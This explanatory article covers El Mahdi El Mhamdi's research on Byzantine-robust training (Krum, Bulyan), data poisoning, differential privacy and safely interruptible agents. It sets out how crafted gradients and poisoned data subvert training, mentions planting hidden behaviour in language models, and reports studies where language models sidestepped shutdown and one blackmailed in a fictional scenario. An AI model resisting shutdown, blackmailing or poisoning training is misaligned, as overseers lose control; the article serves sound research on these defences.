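# El Mahdi El Mhamdi on the safety of large AI models

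## El Mhamdi's career and the problem of untrustworthy participants

El Mahdi El Mhamdi is a computer scientist at École Polytechnique. He studies how machine learning can keep working when some of the people or machines that feed it information are faulty, biased or hostile. Computer scientists call these sources Byzantine participants, a term for members of a distributed system that may behave arbitrarily badly. Much of his work in AI safety starts from this problem. With co-authors, he designed training methods that tolerate a minority of Byzantine participants, argued in 2022 that large AI models cannot be both highly accurate and secure, and wrote a popular book on beneficial AI, *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019). His 2017 paper on agents that do not learn to avoid interruption is separate from this work.

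### Career

El Mhamdi trained as a physicist. In a January 2019 interview, Practical AI's *Staving off disaster through AI safety research*, he recalled studying mathematics and physics in Morocco, then moving to Europe and working on semiconductors for solar cells. During the Arab Spring of 2011, he and some friends founded Mamfakinch, a Moroccan news platform. Their investigations drew a far smaller audience than a three-minute video by an activist with a basic camera, and El Mhamdi began making his own videos to teach physics. Rachid Guerraoui, a computer science professor at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, persuaded him to pursue the project full-time, and he went there in June 2013.

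Guerraoui later supervised his doctorate, which began with the question of how an ant colony, with no ant in charge, redistributes its work after losing some of its foragers. Around 2017 El Mhamdi turned to machine learning, where the failing part is a computer or a user. He defended his thesis, *Robust Distributed Learning* (2020), on 6 March 2020, according to EPFL's record. An undated profile by Polytechnique Insights lists him as both an assistant professor at École Polytechnique and a research scientist at Google. He later left Google, and École Polytechnique's *Strengthening international research in IA with an Alliance Visiting Professorship* (2026) calls him a professor.

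That announcement describes two projects with Micah Goldblum of Columbia University, one on getting more out of scarce high-quality training data and one on why language model training becomes unstable. The bibliography *El Mahdi El Mhamdi* on the csauthors site lists 2025 papers on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it, and on planting hidden behaviour in language models through their training data. El Mhamdi's doctoral student Wassim Bouaziz, who defended his thesis in December 2025 and now works on safety at the French company Mistral, describes using such tampering to mark data so that its owner can detect whether someone has trained a model on it.

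### Training by averaging

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, a list of numbers, until the model makes fewer errors. Each adjustment uses the gradient, a vector that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error on some data. The gradient has one entry per parameter, so the number of entries, called the dimension *d*, can be in the billions.

Developers usually split the work. A central server sends the current parameters to *n* participants, and each participant computes a gradient on its own share of the data and sends it back. The server combines the *n* gradients, uses the result to adjust the parameters slightly, and starts the next round. The participants may be computers in a data centre or people's phones. El Mhamdi also uses the term more loosely to include the users of a video platform, which turns their clicks and comments into gradients.

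Servers commonly combine gradients by averaging them. In *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that averaging gives no protection against even one Byzantine participant. An attacker who wants the average of *n* proposals to equal some vector *U* adds up the honest proposals, subtracts the total from *n* times *U*, and sends the result. For example, suppose each gradient is a single number and four honest participants propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which add up to 4.3. To bring the average of all five proposals to −50, the attacker sends 5 × (−50) − 4.3, or −254.3. The same attack works against any weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights.

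To hit an exact target, an attacker must know what the others sent, and the authors assume that attackers know this. An attacker without that knowledge can still do a lot of harm. If the fifth participant sends 100, the average becomes 20.86, while the average of the honest four is 1.075.

### Krum

The old remedy for single numbers is to rank the proposals and take the middle one, but vectors can't be ranked this way. To illustrate this, El Mhamdi asked listeners of the podcast Practical AI to imagine looking for the median of a million spreadsheets, each with a million cells.

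The theory of distributed computing offered little help. The word "Byzantine" comes from a thought experiment about generals besieging a city, in which a traitor tells one colleague to attack and another to retreat, and the loyal generals cannot work out who lied. Reaching agreement despite traitors requires far more participants when the decision has many dimensions. In Future of Life Institute's *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019), El Mhamdi cited a result by Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy that tolerating 100 traitors in a billion dimensions would require at least 100 billion participants. Training is easier because honest gradients are all estimates of the same slope, so they should resemble one another, and because a trusted server chooses among the gradients it receives.

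The natural rule of choosing the proposal with the smallest total squared distance to all the others withstands one attacker but fails against two. Suppose the five honest proposals are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One attacker sends 1,000, which pulls the average far from the honest values, and an accomplice sends 167.5, exactly the new average. The server picks 167.5 because its total squared distance is about 832,000, while the honest proposals, being so far from 1,000, each total more than a million.

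Krum, the rule that Blanchard, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Julien Stainer devised, ignores distant proposals when it scores a candidate. (Krum was a Bulgarian khan who made war on the Byzantine Empire.) If up to *f* of the *n* participants may be Byzantine, the server proceeds as follows:

1. For each proposal, find its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours among the others.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the proposal's score.
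3. Use the proposal with the lowest score and discard the rest.

In the example with five participants and one attacker, each proposal has two neighbours that count.

| Proposal | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, and 0.9 or 1.3 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.3 and 1.1 | about 19,523 |

Krum picks 1.0. It also defeats the two conspirators, because the score of the 167.5 proposal now includes its distance to three honest neighbours and comes to about 83,000.

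An attacker can still get a vector selected by Krum by sending something close to the honest proposals. The preprint *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves that this can do only limited harm. To be selected, a Byzantine vector must score no worse than any honest one. Each honest vector has *f* + 1 others outside its neighbourhood, and at most *f* of those can be Byzantine, so at least one honest vector lies farther away than every Byzantine neighbour. The distances between honest vectors therefore limit the honest vector's score, and so limit the selected vector's score too.

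The guarantee holds only if 2*f* + 2 < *n* and the honest gradients are fairly accurate. Their typical error, multiplied by a factor that depends on *n* and *f*, must stay below the length of the true gradient. The factor is about 4.2 for five participants and one attacker. For 100 participants and ten attackers it is about 21, so the typical honest error must stay below roughly 5% of the true gradient's length. Participants can reduce their error by computing each gradient on more data, but the true gradient also shrinks as training nears a resting point, so the condition eventually fails there. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that training reaches a region where the error surface is almost flat. Krum is computationally efficient, since its computing time grows with the square of *n* but only in proportion to *d*.

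Krum wastes information by using one proposal and discarding the rest. The preprint suggested averaging the *m* proposals with the lowest scores, but left open whether this variant was safe. Practitioners came to prefer it, under the name MultiKrum, without a proof. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, including El Mhamdi, supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026). They measure how far a rule's output can land from the honest average, relative to the spread of the honest vectors around that average. With 100 participants and ten attackers, their formulas put Krum's worst case between 1.1 and 2.6 times the spread, and that of MultiKrum, averaging 90 proposals, between 0.7 and 1.6. These bounds favour MultiKrum, but because the ranges overlap, they don't prove that its worst case is smaller in this setting.

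### Room for manoeuvre in high dimension

Krum scores a vector by its overall distance from others. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), showed that this can let an attacker make a large change to a single coordinate. Suppose honest gradients differ by about 0.001 in each of a million coordinates. The distance between two of them is then 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. The average of many such gradients lies closer to each of them, at a distance of about 0.7. An attacker can start from that average, shift one coordinate by 0.7, which is seven hundred times the normal disagreement, and still be no farther from the honest gradients than they are from one another. This leeway grows with √*d*. A neural network's error surface has many valleys, and an attacker can steer training into a bad one by pushing a little at every step. Training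 still converges, as the Krum theorem guarantees, but to a useless model. The attack worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, and El Mhamdi told the Future of Life Institute that models with 100,000 parameters or fewer were already large enough for it. The paper's remedy, Bulyan, applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a group of proposals, then goes through the coordinates one at a time and keeps only values near the median. This cuts the leeway to the order of 1/√*d*, and in the experiments training went as well as if no attacker had taken part. Bulyan has a stricter limit on attackers, *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3, so among 100 participants it tolerates 24, compared with 48 under Krum's theorem.

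### Heterogeneity, data poisoning and differential privacy

The Krum proof assumes that honest participants all draw their data from the same source, but phone users write in different languages about different things, so the gradients computed from their data differ. The degree of this difference is called heterogeneity. It makes attackers harder to detect and can also lead Krum to reject honest participants. If the proposal of 100 in the table had come from an honest user with unusual data, Krum would still have rejected it. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in local datasets among the causes of Byzantine failure, alongside software bugs and deliberate attacks. Estimating the honest average when some of the vectors come from attackers is called robust mean estimation, and heterogeneity limits how accurately any rule can do it. Bareilles and colleagues restate that with ten attackers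 among 100 participants, the worst-case error of any rule is at least about a third of the spread among the honest vectors.

Data poisoning means supplying training data chosen to distort what a model learns. Many more attackers can do this than the few who can send a server whatever vector they like, because they can post a video, write a review or edit a web page that a developer will later collect. The developer computes the gradients honestly, but the poisoned data distorts them, even if all the training takes place on one machine. Poisoners have less freedom than Byzantine participants, because they can only cause gradients that some piece of data would produce. Bareilles and colleagues nonetheless cite work suggesting that the two kinds of attack are equivalent, which is why they think robust aggregation matters beyond distributed training.

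Differential privacy protects participants from whoever studies the finished model. It guarantees that removing one person's data barely changes the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. In the basic version, no probability may change by more than a factor of *e* to the power ε (epsilon). That is about 10% at ε = 0.1 and a factor of 148 at ε = 5, so smaller values mean stronger privacy. Developers usually obtain the guarantee by adding random noise to the gradients. This noise conflicts with the condition for Krum's accuracy, restated in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), that honest gradients contain little noise.

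### Why he calls this AI safety

El Mhamdi told Practical AI that when he said to friends that he had moved into AI safety, they thought of killer robots and rogue cars in the far future. He replied that the killer robots were already here, "very dumb and primitive", in the form of recommender systems, the programs that choose what a platform shows its users next. His example was a young couple who search for medical advice on vaccines. The platform offers them a video about a pharmaceutical conspiracy, then another like it. He pointed out that the World Health Organization had just listed vaccine hesitancy as a threat to public health, and cited a 30% rise in measles.

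He used averaging to connect this to the mathematics. A billionaire who walks into a room of poorly paid academics makes the people there millionaires on average. He argued that a few hyperactive accounts could similarly produce gradients large enough to pull a platform's model towards their cause. Lucas Perry, who interviewed him for the Future of Life Institute, asked why 20 bad accounts would matter among 10,000 good ones. El Mhamdi answered that such accounts comment early, attract replies and publish follow-up videos, which could all give their behaviour more weight.

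El Mhamdi said he did not know how the platforms weighted behaviour, and he did not claim that poisoning alone explained what had happened on YouTube. The link he drew between averaged gradients and unvaccinated children is therefore a conjecture about systems he could not inspect. A platform that capped each account's influence would already have reduced the billionaire effect.

At the conference where Perry interviewed him, most people El Mhamdi talked to thought that a superintelligent AI would recognise poisoned data by itself. After changing his mind three times in three months, he disagreed, because an AI with a deadline must rely on information from others, who can lie. But he thought work should start with the recommender systems people were already using, and that solving the problem there would probably help later. Even for recommender systems, his algorithms needed an honest majority.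 He doubted that one existed on vaccines, since people who trust vaccines seldom make videos about them, and he had begun to look for ways to give recognised medical institutions more weight than everyone else.

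## Agents that do not learn to avoid interruption: the 2017 paper

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that its designers attach to outcomes. Stopping the agent in the middle of a task usually reduces its reward, so it may learn to avoid the situations in which people stop it, or to make stopping it harder. An agent is safely interruptible if it does not learn to avoid, or adapt to, such interventions. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Hadrien Hendrikx and Alexandre Maurer extended this property from one agent to several that learn side by side. They wrote that installing a kill switch is no technical challenge, and that the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to get around it. El Mhamdi returned to his doubts about off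 switches in *Le fabuleux chantier*.

### Safe interruptibility for one agent

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong gave the original definition in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They imagined a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its designers cared more about the boxes outside.

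Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy, such as "stop moving", with probability θ, and otherwise carries on. θ has to rise towards 1 over time so that the agent eventually obeys almost every press. It can't equal 1 from the start, because an agent that always stopped in some situation would never learn what its other actions there lead to. The agent is safely interruptible when the policy it learns would, in the long run, collect as much reward as possible if the interruptions stopped.

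Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property if the agent explores enough. The agent keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*x*, *a*) for every state *x* and action *a*, which estimates the total reward that will follow. When action *a* in state *x* brings reward *r* and leads to state *y*, the agent updates the entry:

*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*x*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*y*, *a*′)]

Here α sets the speed of learning, γ makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available in *y*. The update uses the value of the best next action, even if an operator then forces the agent to take another.

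A related algorithm, SARSA, updates its estimates using the value of the next action the agent actually takes, so forced actions affect them. Orseau and Armstrong illustrated this with two states and γ = 0.5. An agent can stay in the first state for a reward of 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8 in total. It can also pass through the second state and collect 1 per step, which would be worth 2 without interruptions, but an interruption in that state forces it to take an action that gives no reward. If θ is at least 0.5, the second option is worth no more than 1.75, so SARSA learns to stay in the first state, where no one interrupts it. The fix is to draw the next action used in each update from the agent's ordinary policy, ignoring the action the operator forced.

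### Two cars

El Mhamdi and his co-authors illustrated the problem of several agents with two self-driving cars on a narrow, endless road. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind, which cannot pass. Each car earns a reward for reaching its destination quickly and a penalty for being too close to the car ahead. If neither passenger intervenes, the cars learn to drive fast with a large gap between them.

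Now Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns that it is better off taking the small penalty for tailgating than being delayed, so it follows closely. Adam's brake still works, but he cannot safely use it, even if his car is going too fast on a snowy road.

Bob never interrupts his own car, which learns entirely from what Adam does, so giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for one agent would not solve the problem. A malicious Adam could also brake in patterns that teach Bob's car dangerous habits, which is why El Mhamdi and his co-authors describe their aim as resilience to Byzantine operators.

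The 2016 definition doesn't work in this setting because it compares what an agent learns with an optimal policy. The best policy for Bob's car depends on how Adam's car drives, and that changes as Adam's car learns. A Nash equilibrium, in which neither car would gain by changing its policy alone, is not a reliable substitute, because learning algorithms often fail to reach one even in simple games. El Mhamdi and his co-authors therefore replaced the requirement on what agents eventually learn with one on each step of learning.

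### The definition

A group of agents has dynamic safe interruptibility if it meets two conditions, whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the agents do during them:

- **Infinite exploration.** θ can rise to 1 in such a way that the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
- **Independence from θ.** Given the current tables of all *m* agents, the state and the action, the probability of each possible next table is the same for every θ. In symbols, P(*Q*ₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁾ = *Q* | *Q*ₜ⁽¹⁾, …, *Q*ₜ⁽ᵐ⁾, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, θ) = P(*Q*ₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁾ = *Q* | *Q*ₜ⁽¹⁾, …, *Q*ₜ⁽ᵐ⁾, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) for every agent *i*.

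The tables that learning could settle on are therefore the same with and without interruptions. However, El Mhamdi and his co-authors point out that interruptions still push agents towards some states, so the agents update some entries more often than others. If there are several such tables, an operator's habits of interruption may determine which one learning reaches.

El Mhamdi and his co-authors define a neutral learning rule to identify algorithms that meet the independence condition. A rule is neutral if its update formula does not use θ and if, given the state, the tables and the actions of all the agents, the rest of the experience does not depend on θ. Q-learning is neutral because its experiences contain only the state, the actions, the reward and the next state. The environment produces the reward and the next state from the actions in the same way whether an agent or an operator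 chose them. Ordinary SARSA is not neutral because its experience also includes the next action, which θ influences. Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version of SARSA is neutral.

### How long the agents must explore

The agents choose a random action with probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest value in their table. This probability has to shrink to zero so that the agents eventually use what they have learned, but if it shrinks too fast, they stop exploring too soon. El Mhamdi and his coauthors prove that ε = *c*/log *t* works at step *t*, together with θ = 1 − *c*′/log *t*, where *c* and *c*′ are constants greater than 0 and at most 1. The proof relies only on the steps at which every agent explores and nobody interrupts. The probability of such a step falls so slowly that its sum over all steps is infinite. The extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability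 theory, then guarantees that every action keeps recurring.

This schedule is very slow. With both constants equal to 1, ε is still about 0.07 after a million steps, and θ is about 0.93. At that point, each agent would act at random about 7% of the time when left alone and ignore about 7% of button presses. If operators tried to interrupt two agents at every step, both would explore freely only about once in 36,000 steps. El Mhamdi and his co-authors designed the schedule for this worst case and say that a faster one may be enough in practice.

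Random actions are dangerous in a real car. EPFL's press text, *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* (2017), proposed training shuttle buses in a simulation of the Swiss city of Sion, then installing the trained algorithm in a car with a low exploration rate. Most of the random driving would then happen in the simulation. But a simulation contains only what its builders put in, and the authors want people to be able to interrupt the agents so that they can react to situations the model left out.

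### What the agents can see

The main results depend on how much each agent knows about the others. Joint action learners see what every agent did and keep a value for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and his coauthors prove that these learners satisfy the definition if they use a neutral learning rule and explore enough. The probability of a particular update is a sum over possible rewards and next states. Each term multiplies the probability of that outcome, given all the agents' actions, by the probability that the outcome produces the update. Neither probability depends on θ.

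The theorem covers what the agents learn, not how they choose actions. If an agent chose its actions by predicting the others' behaviour from what it has seen, interruptions would again affect its choices. The authors say the definition should then cover every quantity the policy depends on. They suggest minimax, which picks the action with the best worst case, because it doesn't rely on what the others actually do.

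Keeping a value for every combination of the agents' actions soon becomes impractical, since ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million combinations in every state. Many systems therefore use independent learners, each of which keeps values only for its own actions. El Mhamdi and his coauthors use a small coordination game to prove that these learners can fail to meet the definition.

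Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if their choices match and nothing if they differ. B's table currently gives 1 the higher value, and B also plays 1 whenever an operator interrupts it. If A plays 0, it earns the reward only if B also plays 0. This happens only if nobody interrupts B (probability 1 − θ), B explores (probability ε), and its random choice is 0 (probability 1/2). A's chance of reward is therefore (ε/2)(1 − θ). With ε = 0.2, it is 0.1 when θ = 0 and 0.01 when θ = 0.9.

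A can't observe that someone interrupted B. It observes only that action 0 earns a reward a tenth as often as before, and its table changes to reflect this, so the update depends on θ. A joint action learner would avoid the mistake by keeping separate values for "both play 0" and "A plays 0 and B plays 1", which are 1 and 0 for every θ.

Independent learners do satisfy the definition if they receive a signal after every step showing whether any agent was interrupted, and if they discard the experiences from steps with an interruption. In the game, A then learns only from steps in which B followed its ordinary policy, so A's chance of reward is 0.1 at every θ. But this discards a lot of data. At θ = 0.9, with operators trying to interrupt both agents all the time, only one step in a hundred remains.

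Discarding data can also mislead an agent, as Orseau and Armstrong had warned. If an agent dropped every experience that ended in a particular state, it would learn to treat that state as unreachable. The 2017 model rules this out because the interruption comes before the action and so can't depend on the outcome. An operator who reacted to the outcome within the same step would break this assumption.

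### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews of *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. One reviewer praised the theory but asked for more general guidance on how to prove dynamic safe interruptibility for other algorithms. Another thought the setting "very limited" and wanted at least synthetic experiments to show how the exploration schedule would perform. The published main text has no experiments, so it doesn't show how much learning slows down or how often real agents would pick up the habit of Bob's car.

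The same reviewer found discarding experiences "overly strong" and asked what would change if agents could share a model of the interruptions. Another reviewer noted that cars from different manufacturers may not exchange information at all. In the published version, El Mhamdi and colleagues conceded that safe interruptibility may be impossible for agents that do not communicate, and that cars would need common communication rules.

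A reviewer also asked whether the new definition implies the old one, or the reverse. Neither implies the other. An agent that explores but never changes its table satisfies both of the new conditions, since its table can't depend on θ, but it learns nothing and so fails the old definition. Conversely, a single agent that uses ordinary SARSA for its first hundred updates and Q-learning from then on violates the new definition, because its early updates depend on θ, but it still ends up with the optimal policy. The 2017 definition protects learning from one kind of distortion but does not guarantee that the agents will learn anything useful.

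The most technical objection concerned Lemma 1, which shows that discarding experiences removes the influence of θ. In the proof, the authors move the probability that nobody interrupts outside a sum over the other agents' actions, but the reviewer believed that this probability varied with those actions. In the preprint, however, the authors multiply the probability that nobody interrupts, given only the learner's own action, by the probability of the others' actions, given that nobody interrupts. The learner's action is fixed throughout the sum, so the first factor is constant and the step is valid. The lemma's statement is unchanged in the published paper.

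The restriction to lookup tables matters more, because changing one entry in a table leaves the others alone, whereas the values in a neural network share parameters, so an update for one state can alter the estimates for many others. Everything the agent learns then depends on how often it visits each state, and the definition allows interruptions to change how often that happens. El Mhamdi and colleagues recognised that a network might overfit the states that interruptions push agents into. They proposed replaying stored experiences and favouring those from long stretches without interruptions. They thought this would probably solve the problem but did not test it. They also argued that their definition suits neural networks better than the old one because it doesn't require a proof that learning reaches the optimum.

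### Later work and language models

*Parenting* (2019) takes a different approach to interruption, training an agent on a person's preferences between clips of its behaviour. In a small grid world, the agent could press a button that removed the risk of interruption. An agent rewarded for speed learns to press it. The agent trained on human preferences did not press it in any of 100 trials, each run after 50 questions to the person. This result depends on the person never preferring a clip in which the agent avoids interruption.

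Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, point out that research on safe interruptibility covers interruptions during training but not after deployment. They simulated a drone whose neural network has a memory. When a supervisor takes over the steering, the memory keeps changing in response to manoeuvres the network did not choose, and the drone collides more often once it regains control. The best of their three redesigned networks cut these collisions by 74%. An agent that has learned nothing wrong from interruptions could therefore still be dangerous after one. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) notes that interruptibility has received less attention for language-based agents that deliberate in groups.

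Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that some leading language models sidestepped shutdown to finish a task, and one resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Instructions to allow shutdown greatly reduced the resistance in most cases, and clearer instructions removed it in a follow-up test of three models. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but considers the evidence too narrow to show that future systems would resist when the result would be catastrophic.

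The 2017 theorems do not cover such models. Language models are neural networks, and developers often train them with methods that adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods are safely interruptible. A more basic mismatch is that the models in the shutdown tests did not acquire their resistance by updating on past interruptions. They read about the coming shutdown in a message or a file and could infer that it would keep them from finishing their task. A model whose parameters no longer change meets the independence condition automatically, yet it can still disable its off switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent's actions at any point, using controls that sit outside the agent's reasoning and that it cannot tamper with.

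## The argument that large AI models cannot be both accurate and secure

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Lê-Nguyên Hoang and four co-authors argued that large AI models cannot be both highly accurate and secure. They use "large AI models" to mean very large models trained mostly on user-generated data, including language models and recommender systems. "Safety" here means keeping the training data private and resisting people who poison it, not preventing models from pursuing goals of their own or resisting shutdown. An earlier title, *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models*, described the content better. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey. The authors adapted both of their main theorems from earlier papers and contributed the reasoning that links them to large AI models.

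### The premises

The argument starts from the training data. Users produce most of it, so it contains private information, and fake accounts add to it. Facebook alone reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019, as Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues note in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022). The data is also heterogeneous. Because the argument concerns models with trillions of parameters, the gradients computed from the data have an enormous dimension.

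The next premise is that high accuracy requires memorisation. El Mhamdi and his co-authors cite Vitaly Feldman's 2020 work on the "long tail" of data, the many facts and expressions that appear only once or twice in a dataset. If a model treats these rare examples as noise, it will get similar cases wrong later, but fitting them means storing something about the individual people who supplied them.

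El Mhamdi and his coauthors then connect learning to averaging. Developers train models by repeatedly averaging gradients. In one textbook problem, each user *n* holds a vector *x*ₙ, and the model must find the θ that minimizes the sum of the squared distances ‖θ − *x*ₙ‖². The solution is the average of the users' vectors. An algorithm that could learn anything securely could therefore also compute averages securely, so any limit on secure averaging is a limit on secure learning in general.

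The proof shows that no algorithm can beat the limit on every learning problem, but predicting text might be one of the easier ones. A developer also doesn't need the exact average, only an estimate good enough to produce a useful model.

### The privacy bound

Suppose *N* users each hold a vector with *d* entries and a length of at most Δ, and a server wants to publish the average with differential privacy for every user. The authors adapted a theorem that Kattis and Nikolov proved in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width* (2016). Whatever private method the server uses, there is some set of vectors for which its expected squared error is at least a constant times

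σ *d*Δ² / (*N*² (log 2*d*)⁴)

The factor σ grows as the privacy requirement gets stricter. One person can move the average by about Δ/*N*, so the server must add enough noise in each of the *d* directions to hide a shift of that size.

El Mhamdi and his coauthors expect Δ to grow like √*d*, because a vector with *d* entries of about 1 has length √*d*. The bound then becomes *d*²/*N*², ignoring the logarithm and the privacy factor. They conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters, which is impossible for a model with trillions of parameters.

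That conclusion depends on measuring the error in absolute terms. Relative to Δ, the squared error is only about *d*/*N*², so the number of users needs to grow in proportion to √*d*. For a trillion parameters, √*d* is a million, so with a billion users and the same simplifications, the error would be about 0.1% of Δ.

Kattis and Nikolov also proved their bound only for target errors well below Δ, a condition missing from the 2022 version. They explain that some such condition is necessary because an algorithm that ignores the data and always answers zero is perfectly private, and its error never exceeds Δ, however large *d* is.

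### The poisoning bound

In the second theorem, a server estimates the average of the honest users, knowing that *f* of the *N* users are attackers but not which ones. No method can guarantee an error below *f*Δ/(*N* − *f*).

A small example shows the whole argument of the proof. Ten users each send a server a number between −1 and 1, and the server must estimate the average of the honest users' numbers. One user is lying. Nine report −1 and one reports +1. If the liar is the user who reported +1, the honest average is −1. If the liar is one of the other nine, the honest users are eight at −1 and one at +1, and their average is −7/9. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The two possible averages are 2/9 apart, so any answer is at least 1/9 away from one of them. The best choice is the midpoint, −8/9.

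In the general case, *N* − *f* users take the place of the nine and report a vector of length Δ, while *f* users take the place of the tenth and report its opposite. The two possible honest averages are then 2*f*Δ/(*N* − *f*) apart, and the unavoidable error is half that distance.

The proof needs only one dimension, and a large *d* makes the bound worse only if it also makes the users' vectors longer. One attacker can do unlimited damage to a plain average, but not under the theorem's assumption that no vector is longer than Δ. If the server enforces that limit and then takes a plain average, the attackers can cause an error of at most 2*f*Δ/*N*, less than twice the unavoidable minimum. In the example, the plain average is −0.8 and its worst possible error is 0.2.

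### How large is a squared error of a million?

As a rough illustration, the authors assume one attacker per thousand users, which they call extremely optimistic, and a model with 10¹² parameters. They find that no method can then guarantee a squared error below about 10⁶.

This figure comes from setting Δ² = *d*. The paper does not convert it into a distance or compare it with Δ. As a distance, the error is about 1,000, or 0.1% of the vectors' maximum length of 1,000,000.

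The figure of 10⁶ also depends on the units. If a typical gradient entry were 0.001 instead of 1, the same attackers would cause a squared error of 1. The percentage doesn't depend on units, but it compares the error with the longest vector a user could send, while training follows the honest average. That average can be much shorter, because the vectors of users who want different things partly cancel out. An error of 1,000 would hardly matter if the average had a length of 100,000, but the attackers could reverse its direction if its length were 500.

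The most informative measure is therefore the error divided by the length of the honest average. The guarantee for Krum also depends on how these two quantities compare. The theorem does not specify the length, which probably shrinks late in training. The same error would then be more harmful.

### From the theorems to real models

Both theorems prove only that some bad dataset exists. The poisoning proof uses users at opposite extremes, whereas real users agree about many things, such as the grammar of their language. El Mhamdi and his co-authors call heterogeneity the bottleneck. They accept that training can resist poisoning if most users are honest and each supplies enough data drawn independently from the same source, and that such training is intuitively private too, since removing one user would change little. But they consider these conditions unrealistic for most large AI models,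 and they criticise the theory that assumes them, citing the Krum paper that El Mhamdi co-wrote as one example.

Real data lie between identical users and users at opposite extremes, so how insecure a model must be depends on how much its users' gradients differ. Three of the seven authors returned to this question with two other colleagues in *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023). The paper called the established lower bounds for heterogeneous data "essentially vacuous" and said they did not match experiments. Those bounds assume a fixed limit on how far honest gradients can spread, as the 2022 theorem assumes a fixed limit on their length. In one test with three attackers and seven honest participants, who each held a single, different data point, a robust method still trained a simple model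 successfully.

They replaced the fixed limit with one that rises with the length of the average gradient, at a rate *B*. They then proved a new lower bound on the error and found that heterogeneity reduces the share of attackers that any method can tolerate from one half to 1/(2 + *B*²), which is a third when *B* = 1. Their result weakens the case for enormous unavoidable errors, but it also shows that a smaller share of attackers can defeat some systems.

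Another gap is between the size of a change in a model's parameters and its effect on behaviour. Swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, can change the parameters a lot without changing any output, while a small change in the parameters may be enough to alter the answer to one important question. The distance from the honest average is therefore an unreliable guide to harm.

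The argument also depends on a link between false gradients and poisoned data. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that for any false gradients that settle over time, some poisoned dataset produces almost the same model. Their theorem covers systems that learn a personal model for each user. It requires convex error surfaces, which have no separate valleys where training can get stuck, and neural networks do not meet this condition.

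In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024), Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier later tested the connection on neural networks by training image classifiers on poisoned pictures. In the worst case, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a classifier's accuracy to chance level. Poisoned data was less effective overall than false gradients, because the attacker could adjust only 3,072 numbers in each picture. The simulated attacker could see the model's parameters and prepare new pictures at every step of training, which someone posting on the web cannot do. The experiments therefore show that poisoned data can be as destructive as false gradients, but not that an ordinary poisoner could do this much damage.

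### A private language model

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model it had trained from scratch with differential privacy. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a privacy level of ε ≤ 2. They gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each of about a million training data samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even counting near-copies.

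Differential privacy made VaultGemma much less accurate. The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of a later Google model of the same size without differential privacy, and with those of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
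| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

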